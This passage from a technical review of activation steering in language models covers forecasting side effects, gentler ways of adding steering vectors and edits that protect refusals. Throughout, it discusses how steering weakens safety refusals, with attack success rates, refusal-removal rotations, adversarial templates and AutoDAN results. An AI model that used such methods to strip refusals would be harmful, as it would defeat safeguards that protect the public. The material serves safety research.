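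The prompts used to measure refusal also matter. A direction built from harmful requests should be most informative about harmful requests, but only 16 of the 96 prompts that Ong and colleagues used were borderline harmful, and a request such as "Book me a flight" gives a model little reason to refuse. They also seem to have used their own steering vector for strict refusals as the refusal direction, which may differ from a direction computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Running their roughly 50 vectors on the harmful requests from the other two refusal studies would show how much of the disagreement is due to the prompts.

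Until someone does that, it seems sensible to treat a clearly negative cosine with the refusal direction as a warning, but not to treat a cosine near zero as evidence of safety.

### The limit set by symmetry

Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of thoroughness on uncertainty as for the effect of uncertainty on thoroughness. The scan showed that those two effects have opposite signs, as do 18% to 26% of the pairs in which both effects are significant. For each of these pairs, any symmetric measure must get the sign of one effect wrong.

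One error in each of those pairs means 9% to 13% of the effects have the wrong sign, so a symmetric measure could still predict the sign correctly 87% to 91% of the time. Symmetry is therefore probably not the main reason cosine similarity does badly.

### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecast avoids the symmetry problem by representing the steered behavior and the measured behavior differently. It also estimates how the model's layers change the steering vector's effect. For each model, they collected 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers and had the judge score them on all 67 behaviors. They also recorded activations at the injection layer, where the steering vector would be added, and at a readout layer four or five layers later.

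For each behavior, they trained a linear probe, a vector r that predicts the judge's score from the readout activation. A probe only has to detect a behavior in ordinary text, so even behaviors that don't respond to steering can have one.

They then fitted a matrix W that predicts the readout activation from the injection activation, using ridge regression:

minimize Σ ‖h_readout − W h_injection‖² + λ‖W‖²

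The second term penalizes large entries in W. Without it, a matrix with millions of entries could fit a couple of thousand answers perfectly and predict new ones badly. The forecast for steering with v is

predicted effect = ⟨Wv, r⟩

where the angle brackets mean the dot product. Wv estimates what the push will look like at the readout layer, and r converts that into a change in the measured behavior.

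For example, suppose activations have only two entries, v is (1, 0) and the probe for empathy is (0.2, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.2, which suggests that steering will increase empathy. But if the layers in between turn v into (0.9, −0.4), the dot product becomes 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.14, which suggests a decrease.

### How accurate the forecast is

The researchers compared the predicted and measured side effects of each vector, using only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably. They also tested how well the forecast ranked different vectors by their effect on one behavior. The table gives the range of rank correlations over the three models:

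| Method | Ranking one vector's side effects | Ranking vectors by their effect on one behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Cosine similarity after whitening | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.32 |
| Probe without the matrix W | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| Copying the results of the most similar behavior already measured | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.52 |

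The forecast is better than cosine similarity but far from accurate. It also relied slightly on steering data, because the researchers chose the penalty λ by checking forecasts against the measured side effects of other behaviors. With a fixed penalty, the correlations for ranking one vector's side effects were 0.27 to 0.35.

The probes seem to be the weak part of the forecast. When Ong and colleagues replaced Wv with the actual change that steering caused at the readout layer, the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.45. Fitting new readout vectors to measured side effects raised them to 0.65 to 0.70. Probes trained on ordinary text may be inaccurate on steered activations, and fixing this requires the steering experiments that the forecast is meant to avoid.

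The forecast is more useful for predicting whether a behavior will increase or decrease. In the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it predicted the direction correctly 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it covers more cases, since cosine similarity needs a working steering vector for the measured behavior as well as the steered one.

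When a flagged effect was among the largest tenth, its predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time, but the flagged cases included only about a fifth of those large effects. Flagging half of all cases caught 62% to 69% of the large effects, and the predicted sign was right for at least 85% of those caught.

A simple average worked better than the forecast for finding the largest effects. This method ranked behaviors by their average change under other vectors. Of its top five behaviors, 2.1 to 2.7 were among the largest effects, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the forecast. Some behaviors are easy to change regardless of which vector is used. However, the method requires results from earlier steering experiments on the same model.

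### How an auditor can use it

Forecasting saves little work when a developer has only one vector to check. It uses 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers, about as many as the 1,920 steered answers in a direct scan, and the scan is much more reliable. Forecasting saves more work when a developer has dozens of candidate vectors for one model, because the same probes and the same W can be reused for all of them.

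In that case, the length of Wv can help decide which vectors to test first. Its rank correlation with a vector's total side effects was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. Differences in steering strength accounted for part of this, and controlling for them lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56. The correlation for the smaller Gemma model was then no longer significant.

For each remaining vector, an auditor can list the behaviors that earlier vectors changed most and use the forecast to predict whether each will increase or decrease. If the forecast predicts less empathy, for example, the test should include more messages from upset users. A team that keeps the results of its scans can also look up the most similar behavior it has already measured. This usually works better than the forecast alone, and combining the two worked better still.

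The forecast shouldn't be used to skip a safety test. On a set of ten safety behaviors, its rank correlation was only 0.11 in the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.13 for the simple average, and 0.07 in Qwen, compared with 0.18. The prompts also lacked the adversarial wording that made lost refusals much easier to see in other studies.

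## Changing how the vector is added

Steering can cause damage even when the vector points in the right direction, because of how the vector is added. In that case, a developer can keep the direction and change the operation. Researchers have proposed several such changes, based on different theories of the cause. Adding the vector may make the norm of the activations too large, disturb features unrelated to the behavior, affect more tokens than necessary, or draw the model's attention away from relevant words.

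Any of these repairs can appear to reduce side effects just by weakening the steering. A fair test adjusts each method until they all change the steered behavior equally, then compares the damage. Only the tests of COAST, which tries to protect sensitive directions, and SKOP, which tries to protect attention, come close to doing this.

### Restoring the original length

Adding a vector usually lengthens the activation, and later layers may work badly with inputs of unusual length. The obvious fix is to shrink the result back to the original length:

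h' = (h + αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

Suppose v is perpendicular to the activation and the relative strength is 0.75. The sum is 1.25 times as long as the original activation and points 37 degrees away from it. Rescaling the sum to the original length doesn't change that angle, so it won't help if the change of direction causes the damage.

The benefit of restoring the length should also depend on where the developer adds the vector. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, so the next layer gets the same input whether or not the developer has restored the length. Restoring it still has some effect, because each layer adds its output to the stream, and that output has less influence when the stream's length is too large. If the developer adds the vector after the rescaling step, the extra length passes directly into the layer and could, for example, make attention more extreme.

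With the length restored, addition is just a rotation toward v, as Vu and Nguyen showed in *Angular Steering* (2025). If v has length 1, the angle θ between the new activation and v satisfies

tan θ = ‖h⊥‖ / (h·v + α)

where h⊥ is the part of h that is perpendicular to v. Each increase in α turns the activation less than the one before. Starting from a right angle, relative strengths of 0.75, 1.5 and 3 turn it by 37, 56 and 72 degrees.

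### Rotating within a fixed plane

This kind of rotation takes place in the plane that contains v and the whole activation, so turning toward v shrinks everything else the activation holds. Vu and Nguyen suspect that this is how addition disturbs unrelated features. Their method, Angular Steering, rotates within a fixed plane and leaves everything outside that plane unchanged:

h' = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

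Here h_P is the part of h that lies in the plane, and θ is the angle the developer chooses. The plane's axes are b₁, the refusal direction, and b₂, a perpendicular direction that captures how the refusal direction varies from layer to layer. The length of the activation stays the same.

Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in 10-degree steps around the circle. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters refused to create a hoax website at 20 degrees and complied at 200 degrees. At each angle, they also gave every model 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

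Accuracy mostly stayed close to the unsteered level around the whole circle, and was sometimes higher. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose accuracy fell on every benchmark between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen think a competing feature lies in this model's plane, which they expect to happen more often in small models. Part of the drop on GSM8K occurred because the model often found the right number but didn't format it as the scoring program expected. If the small model's circle resembles the larger one's, the drop covers much of the range in which steering removes refusals, so a developer who wanted that effect couldn't simply avoid those angles.

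The other models' scores may have stayed steady partly because the method did not steer much of the benchmark text. The tests used an adaptive version, which rotates an activation only if it already points somewhat toward refusal, and activations on harmless text tend to point the other way. Without this rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and the Qwen model answered English prompts with scattered refusal phrases in Chinese. The larger models stayed coherent.

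Vu and Nguyen also tried the adaptive version in the plane that ordinary addition uses. The highest perplexity at any angle was 35.1 in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 56.7 in the small Qwen model, compared with 2.3 and 4.0 in the fixed plane. But the same angle can change an activation by different amounts in the two planes. If an activation's projection onto the fixed plane is 10% of the activation's length, even a half turn changes the activation by no more than 20% of its length. A half turn in the plane that addition uses can reverse the whole activation, which would ruin almost any text.

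The fixed plane kept Gemma fluent but hardly steered it. In the plane of ordinary addition, the best rotation made the model give harmful answers to 62.5% of 104 harmful requests, the same rate as addition itself. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later tested the fixed plane in the same model and got a success rate below 10%.

### Steering only some tokens

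Developers usually add the vector at every token, and each addition is another chance to damage the text. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether fewer additions would do. At each token, their method adds the vector with probability p:

h'ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv, where mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

The random variable mₜ has a Bernoulli distribution, so they call this Bernoulli sparse steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model using a combination of ten sparse autoencoder features. They aimed to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic, or continuations of neutral text express fear or sadness.

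In Llama, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For emotions, the share had to be higher, and steering 70% of the tokens gave more than 75% of the full effect. In Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered.

How much of the effect remains seems to depend on whether full steering has already reached its limit. When p was lowered from 0.9 to 0.5 in Gemma, the reduction in toxicity fell by only a tenth, from 0.263 to 0.237, while the increase in fear fell by more than half, from 0.251 to 0.108.

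These runs all used the strength that worked best for steering every token, so the sparse versions also steered less in total. Eshraghi and colleagues write that sparse steering gives better fluency for the same change in behavior, but their fluency tests compare runs at equal strength, not at equal change in behavior. Their comparison of steering random tokens with steering an opening block of tokens matches the share of tokens steered, but it doesn't match the change in behavior either.

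A control that steers every token more weakly is missing. If damage grows with the square of the strength, as Wolf and colleagues argue, this should work better than skipping tokens, which would reduce damage only in proportion to the total steering. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength rises as p falls, and a higher strength would offset some of the reduction in damage. Sparse steering doesn't guarantee fluent text either. With half the tokens steered toward fear, one sample included "something I going to tell me going to be okay".

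The main experiments also used three measures to prevent broken text. One restores the activation's length, another keeps its component along v between 0 and 40, and the third lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. On part of the Gemma toxicity data, using all three reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third.

This is a large improvement, but Eshraghi and colleagues switched the guards on together, so the result doesn't show how much of it came from restoring the length. The penalty on repeated tokens would reduce repetition even in an unsteered model.

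The guards may also weaken the steering. If an activation's component along v was already 10, adding this task's strength of 35 would raise it to 45, and the limit would bring it back to 40, leaving a push of only 30. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the steering was identical in both conditions, but they don't report how much toxicity fell with the guards on and off, so its effect may have differed even though the nominal strength was the same.

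### Protecting the costly directions

The methods so far treat a change of a given size as equally harmful in every direction. Nguyen and colleagues assume that some directions are more costly to disturb, and their method, COAST, looks for the least costly change that still achieves a set alignment with the steering vector. With the activation h and the vector v both scaled to length 1, the new activation x is the solution to

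minimize (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and x·v = c

Here c is the required alignment and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. Σ penalizes changes more along directions in which activations are usually large. After finding x, the method restores the activation's original length.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. Changing the first by 1 does 4 units of damage, changing the second by 1 does 1 unit, and damage grows with the square of the change. The steering vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation has to move by 1 along it.

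| Method | Change in the activation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08 |
| Least costly change | (0.21, 1.10) | 0.17 + 1.20 = 1.37 |

Both changes move the activation equally far along the steering vector. The second is slightly longer but does a third less damage because it mostly avoids the sensitive coordinate. The example omits the condition on length because, in two dimensions, at most two points can satisfy both conditions, which would leave almost no choice.

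With both conditions, the solution has the form

x = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (Σh − (μ/2)v)

where I is the identity matrix, and λ and μ are numbers that make x satisfy the two conditions. If several pairs of numbers do, the one with the lowest cost gives the answer. Finding it exactly for every token would be slow, so Nguyen and colleagues use an approximation. They first rotate h straight toward or away from v until it reaches the required alignment, which would be the best answer if every direction cost the same. Then they take one step that lowers the cost without changing the length or the alignment. This made text generation 0.9% to 4% slower than with no steering.

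The COAST paper tested its method on removing refusals in four models, so a higher attack success rate means stronger steering. At equal success rates, accuracy on small versions of six benchmarks was up to 20% higher with COAST than with ordinary addition.

The cost matrix probably deserves little of the credit, though. The simple rotation that COAST starts from, known as Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), did almost as well on its own:

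| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

These are averages over the whole range of steering strengths. Nguyen and colleagues did not match the two methods on effect, but the success rates were close. COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher on GSM8K in all four models. That could be a real benefit for written solutions, but the test had only 100 problems. It's also possible that a single step away from Slerp's answer is too short to show the cost matrix's full effect, which a test with the exact solution would settle.

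COAST and Slerp share two features that ordinary addition lacks, and either could explain their advantage. They preserve the activation's length, and they set its target alignment in proportion to its existing alignment with the vector. At the strongest setting, an activation with an alignment of 0.2 ends up at −0.2, while one with an alignment of zero doesn't change. Ordinary addition shifts both by the same amount.

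The evidence for the cost measure is also weak. In the Qwen model, higher cost correlated with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks (correlations stronger than −0.9). But the data came from two methods at many steering strengths, and almost anything that grows with strength would correlate with accuracy in the same way.

Changes along directions with large activations may not be the most damaging. Activations regularly vary widely along these directions, so a model might tolerate changes there better than elsewhere. Whitening, which Ong and colleagues tried when predicting side effects, gives these directions less weight.

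### Keeping attention on the right words

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace much of the damage to attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. (They are a separate team from the one behind SteerCheck.) Attention consists of many units called heads. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can read, then scores each token by

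sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √m

where m is the number of entries in q. Tokens with higher scores get a larger share of the head's attention.

Some researchers steer the queries instead of the residual stream, replacing q with q + αr. This changes the score of token j by α(r·kⱼ)/√m. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the shares unchanged, so only differences between the keys matter.

A model usually relies on a few tokens; in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. If steering lowers the attention scores of those tokens by 1 relative to the rest, their share falls from 80% to about 60%. Luo and colleagues call such shifts attention rerouting. In one test, the important tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases.

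In one GSM8K problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip. When steered toward seeking power, a Llama model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided.

Preventing all rerouting doesn't work, because steering the queries has no other way to affect the model. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions behind just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. Their method, SKOP, blocks only shifts from important tokens to unimportant ones. For each head it collects the differences between the keys of the two groups on ordinary tasks, and calculates

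M = average of (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ

where a is an important token and b is an unimportant one. It then finds the main directions of M, enough to cover 90% of its total, and removes them from the steering vector:

r' = r − UUᵀr

The columns of U are those directions. SKOP makes this change only in the 20% of heads where the vector would cause the most rerouting, and the other heads get the original vector. Preparing SKOP took less than five minutes on one GPU.

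The table shows the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. Power-seeking scores run from 1 to 4, and the truthfulness score comes from written answers to TruthfulQA. Capability is the average score on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | Capability | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
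| CAA | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Angular Steering | 2.13 | 56.9 | 49.7 | 60.5 |
| Ordinary query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP steered almost as strongly as ordinary query steering but lost only 4 points of capability, compared with 33 for ordinary query steering. Angular Steering also did much less damage than ordinary query steering, but it had less effect on both behaviors, so its row isn't evidence that rotation is safer at equal effect.

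The results for CAA look worse than a careful developer would accept, because Luo and colleagues added its vectors at every layer and chose the strength with the highest steering score, with no limit on damage. A limit on capability loss like Raj's would have led to a weaker setting.

They also ran a good control for a weaker push. Removing part of a vector makes it shorter, which could reduce damage by itself. So they shortened the original vectors in the same 20% of heads to the lengths SKOP gave them, without changing their direction. Capability here is the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K:

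| Steering of Llama 3.1 8B | Truthfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original vectors in all heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| No steering in the riskiest 20% of heads | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Shortened vectors in those heads | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Shortening the vectors gave almost the same truthfulness as SKOP but left capability 26 points lower. This is the best evidence for any of these repairs, because truthfulness is nearly equal and the length of the vectors can't explain the difference in capability. Leaving the riskiest heads unsteered also preserved much of the capability, but it lost about a third of SKOP's gain in truthfulness.

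Another test compared the methods on 100 GSM8K problems while steering toward power-seeking. Power-seeking scores were again close, at 2.50 for ordinary query steering and 2.43 for SKOP. Accuracy was 53% with ordinary query steering and 70% with SKOP, compared with 75% without steering. The share of answers that wrongly claimed information was missing fell from 11% with ordinary query steering to 1% with SKOP.

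In long texts, SKOP steered better than ordinary query steering and did less damage. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks while retrieving a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. Ordinary query steering produced the quotation marks 36.4% of the time and retrieved the fact 72.6% of the time. SKOP raised these rates to 71.6% and 88.2%. Some damage remained, since the unsteered model retrieved the fact 97.8% of the time. The test used only one model and one formatting instruction.

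The results for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters are harder to judge because ordinary query steering has two different power-seeking scores. Average capability was 57.0 without steering, 24.8 with ordinary query steering and 50.0 with SKOP. The power-seeking score was 1.62 without steering. The main results give 1.93 for ordinary query steering and 2.25 for SKOP, but a separate test of SKOP's settings gives 2.61 for ordinary query steering. By that figure, SKOP kept only 64% of the steering effect, and its smaller capability loss would partly reflect weaker steering.

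SKOP uses examples of ordinary tasks to identify the important tokens, but the choice of tasks isn't critical. Llama's capability score ranged from 42.7 to 52.4 when the examples came from only one kind of task, compared with 55.5 for a mixture and 26.6 for ordinary query steering. Even 250 examples helped considerably.

SKOP works only for steering attention queries. A vector added to the residual stream, such as a CAA vector, also changes the keys and the rest of each layer's computation, so there is no single term to correct. Luo and colleagues measured only capability damage, so SKOP's effect on refusals is unknown. SKOP also doesn't keep the steered behavior out of unrelated tasks. On the pizza problem, the model with SKOP gave the correct total, then described precise payment as a step toward "strategic influence and wealth".

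## Removing the harmful part of the vector

If part of a steering vector causes a side effect, such as weakening refusals, a developer can remove that part before adding the vector to the model's activations. This works if the removed part contributes little to the steered behavior.

The simplest edit is projection, the operation that *Behavioral Couplings* used to make one vector perpendicular to another. For an unwanted direction r of length 1, the formula is

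v′ = v − (v · r) r

Suppose v is (3, −4) and the refusal direction r is (0, 1). Then v · r is −4, so adding v moves activations away from refusal. Subtracting v's projection onto r leaves (3, 0), which is perpendicular to r.

The edited vector is also shorter, with a length of 3 instead of 5. Rescaling it to the old length gives (5, 0), which makes the remaining part 67% stronger. This could strengthen both the steered behavior and any side effects of the remaining part. The overlap in this example is extreme, with a cosine of −0.8. With a cosine of −0.2, rescaling would strengthen the remaining part by only about 2%.

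### Removing the refusal direction

When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their nine CAA vectors without rescaling, the changes in attack success rate shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B with the first adversarial template, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

These averages include both rises and falls in the attack success rate. The edit therefore removed some of the benefit of vectors that had made the model refuse more harmful requests. A developer who only wants to prevent lost refusals could apply the projection only when v · r is negative.

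Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much of the effect remained. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector can be perpendicular to one and still push against another. Later layers may also bring the overlap back.

### Learning which direction to remove

Two of the same researchers then developed constrained ablation, which learns what to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, start with a random direction r and repeat these steps:

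1. Project r out of the steering vector and rescale the result to the original length.
2. Steer with the edited vector on harmful requests, and compare the probability of refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" with the unsteered model's, over the first four tokens.
3. On prompts about the steered behavior, measure the KL divergence between the edited vector's predictions and the original vector's, over 16 tokens.
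4. On harmless requests that sound harmful, measure whether refusal words have become more likely than without steering.
5. Adjust r to make refusals of harmful requests more likely, while keeping the changes in steps 3 and 4 within set limits.

The measure in step 2 is the part of the KL divergence that comes from refusal words:

D = Σ p(s) log [ p(s) / q(s) ]

where p is the unsteered probability of word s and q is the steered one. Suppose there is only one refusal word, with an unsteered probability of 0.6. If steering lowers this to 0.3, D is 0.42. If steering raises it to 0.8, D is −0.17. Because D can be negative, the search can keep making refusals more likely after they have returned to the unsteered level.

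To enforce the two limits, the search minimizes

L_safety + λₑ (L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f (L_false − ε_f)

The three L terms are the measures from steps 2 to 4, and εₑ and ε_f are the limits on changes in the steered behavior and in false refusals. The penalty weights λₑ and λ_f adjust themselves after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (L − ε))

If the limit is 0.003, the measured change is 0.043 and the step size η is 0.25, a weight of 0.40 rises to 0.41. The weight keeps rising while the measured change is above the limit, and falls when the change is below it. Li and Kasneci set the limit for false refusals at zero. A search took about 90 minutes on one data-center GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

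They tested vectors for corrigibility (acceptance of correction), power-seeking and self-awareness at a strength of 1. The harmful requests came in seven forms: plain, in three fixed templates, and reworded by three automated attack methods. The table gives the average attack success rates:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
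| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid only 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase. Constrained ablation undid nearly all of it in Llama and took both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. It also worked against the three automated attacks, which Li and Kasneci had not used in training. In Qwen 14B, the original vectors raised the success rate of one of these attacks, AutoDAN, by 36.7 points, while the edited vectors raised it by only 2.5.

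The edited vectors kept most or all of the original steering effect, averaging 105% of it in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. In Qwen 14B, the average was only about 75% when steering toward the behaviors, but weaker steering can't explain how much the damage fell. If the damage had shrunk in proportion to the steering effect, the attack success rate would still have been about 13 points above the unsteered rate.

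After the edit, the false refusal rate on 250 harmless requests that sounded harmful stayed within 3.2 points of the unsteered rate. But before the edit, steering Llama toward the three behaviors had reduced its false refusals by 2.4 to 5.6 points, and the edit removed most or all of that improvement.

Constrained ablation didn't repair capability losses. When steering toward the behaviors, the original vectors lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the edited vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points.

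### Whether the harmful part is really separate

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. Their best evidence comes from varying how much the edit to the vector may change the steered behavior. In Qwen 14B, the original power-seeking vector raised the behavior score by 1.64 points on a ten-point scale and the attack success rate by 9.9 points. Under the strictest limit, the edited vector kept 93% of the behavioral effect and brought the attack success rate to 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. Loosening the limit tenfold lowered the attack success rate by only another 1.3 points and removed more than half of the remaining behavioral effect.

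Refusals of harmful and harmless requests were harder to separate. Li and Kasneci repeated the search for Llama's corrigibility vector without one or both limits. The original vector had raised the attack success rate by 18.4 points and the behavior score by 1.68. The table gives changes from the unsteered model:

| Limits used in the search | Attack success rate | Behavior score | False refusals |
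|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.6 points | +1.75 | −1.8 points |
| Steered behavior only | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| False refusals only | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without limits, the search found a vector that made the model refuse a great many harmless requests. Removing only one direction can have this effect because projection followed by rescaling can turn a vector to any direction less than 90 degrees from the original. For example, removing (0.28, −0.96) from (3, −4) and rescaling gives (4.8, 1.4), whose second coordinate now pushes toward refusal instead of against it.

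This freedom probably explains why attack success fell below the unsteered rate in the Qwen models, since removing only a harmful part should just return it to that rate. The experiments therefore show that another vector of the same length produces the steered behavior without the lost refusals. That is what a developer needs, but it doesn't prove that the original vector consisted of a useful part and a harmful part. The cosine between the original and edited vectors would measure how much the search changed the vector's direction.

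Li and Kasneci's test of removing more directions provides little evidence about how many directions refusal involves. They tried removing two, four or eight, found no better trade-off, and concluded that one was enough. But by the same geometry, removing several directions and rescaling can't produce any vector that removing one and rescaling couldn't, so the differences must come from how the search proceeded.

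The choice of behaviors also favored the method. Li and Kasneci used the three that were easiest to steer, in models with at most 14 billion parameters, and ran one search per vector. They later tested three more behaviors in Qwen 7B. The original vector for concise answers raised the average attack success rate by 8.0 points, while the edited version lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened answers just as much. A vector for preferring immediate rewards gave a similar result. The third vector, for sycophancy, is a poor test because the original raised sycophancy by only 0.05 points out of ten, so there was almost no effect to preserve.

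Some damage also remains that the averages don't show. At a strength of 1.5, Llama's edited corrigibility vector still raised the attack success rate by 12.5 points with one template, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

Each vector also needs its own search. The directions learned for different behaviors had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of three learned directions from the sycophancy vector, the increase in attack success shrank from 10.6 to 4.7 points. A separate search for that vector brought the rate 5.5 points below normal.

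### Fitting a vector with a protection objective

A developer can also skip projection and adjust the whole vector by gradient descent. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start with a CAA vector v₀ and minimize

L(v) = ‖z(v) − z(v₀)‖² on useful prompts + λ ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on harmful prompts

where z is the activation a few layers after the point of steering. The first term makes the new vector act like the original on prompts where the developer wants the steered behavior. The other makes the model act as if unsteered on harmful requests. Rescaling v to its original length after every step prevents the search from succeeding just by weakening the vector. The method needs only 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes.

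In Qwen 7B, a corrigibility vector raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM reduced it to between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on the layer where it compared activations. In Llama 8B, OPIUM gave rates of 16.9% to 19.7%, below the unsteered rate of 25.6%. Aravindan and colleagues have no rule for choosing the comparison layer, so a developer has to try several on separate validation prompts.

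Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, tested OPIUM on the same Llama model and on two Gemma models, as a baseline for their own repair, which replaces part of a layer. They measured attack success on 1,073 harmful requests, and corrigibility as the probability of the answer that accepts correction:

| Model | Attack success: unsteered | CAA | OPIUM | Corrigibility: unsteered | CAA | OPIUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
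| Gemma-3 (4B) | 11.4% | 45.9% | 38.9% | 77.1% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17.2% | 25.8% | 17.4% | 76.7% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 10.9% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 73.2% | 81.5% | 81.4% |

OPIUM undid almost all of the damage in Llama, but also removed about a third of the steering effect. In the Gemma models, it kept the steering effect but undid only 20% and 29% of the damage. Good results in one model family are therefore weak evidence that the method will work in another.

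Aravindan and colleagues also used OPIUM in reverse, to make a refusal vector cause fewer false refusals. In Qwen, the original vector lowered the attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also lowered full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. OPIUM raised compliance to 61.3%, but the attack success rate rose to 27.5%. In Llama, OPIUM kept half of the safety gain and recovered 43% of the lost compliance, which is about what halving the steering strength might have done.

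Both OPIUM and constrained ablation assume that the unsteered model's response to a harmful request is the right one. Aravindan and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a vector makes a model answer in another language. The model's refusals should be in that language too, but matching the unsteered model would pull them back toward English.

### Making trait vectors perpendicular

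The same projection can make several steering vectors perpendicular to one another, in the hope that each will then change only its own trait. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An LLM judge scored each trait from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between steering up and steering down. The table gives averages over the five vectors, ignoring signs for the side effects:

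| Model | Intended effect, original vectors | Intended effect, perpendicular vectors | Largest side effect, original vectors | Largest side effect, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral (8B) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Even with perpendicular vectors, the largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect. For example, steering Llama toward openness still lowered neuroticism by 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 before.

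Some of this interference may come from the judge, which could rate any cheerful answer as both more agreeable and less neurotic. The steering was also very strong, since the largest possible difference on this scale is 4, and weaker steering might separate the traits better. But *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also found that steering one trait, such as autonomy or persistence, affected others, even though no two of its trait vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086.

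Removing the overlap can reduce fluency and weaken steering. Bhandari and colleagues report lower fluency scores, including a drop from 4.9 to 3.8 for steering toward extraversion, although the 4.9 comes from an earlier paper. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all the trait vectors perpendicular weakened steering substantially, so the researchers adjusted only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

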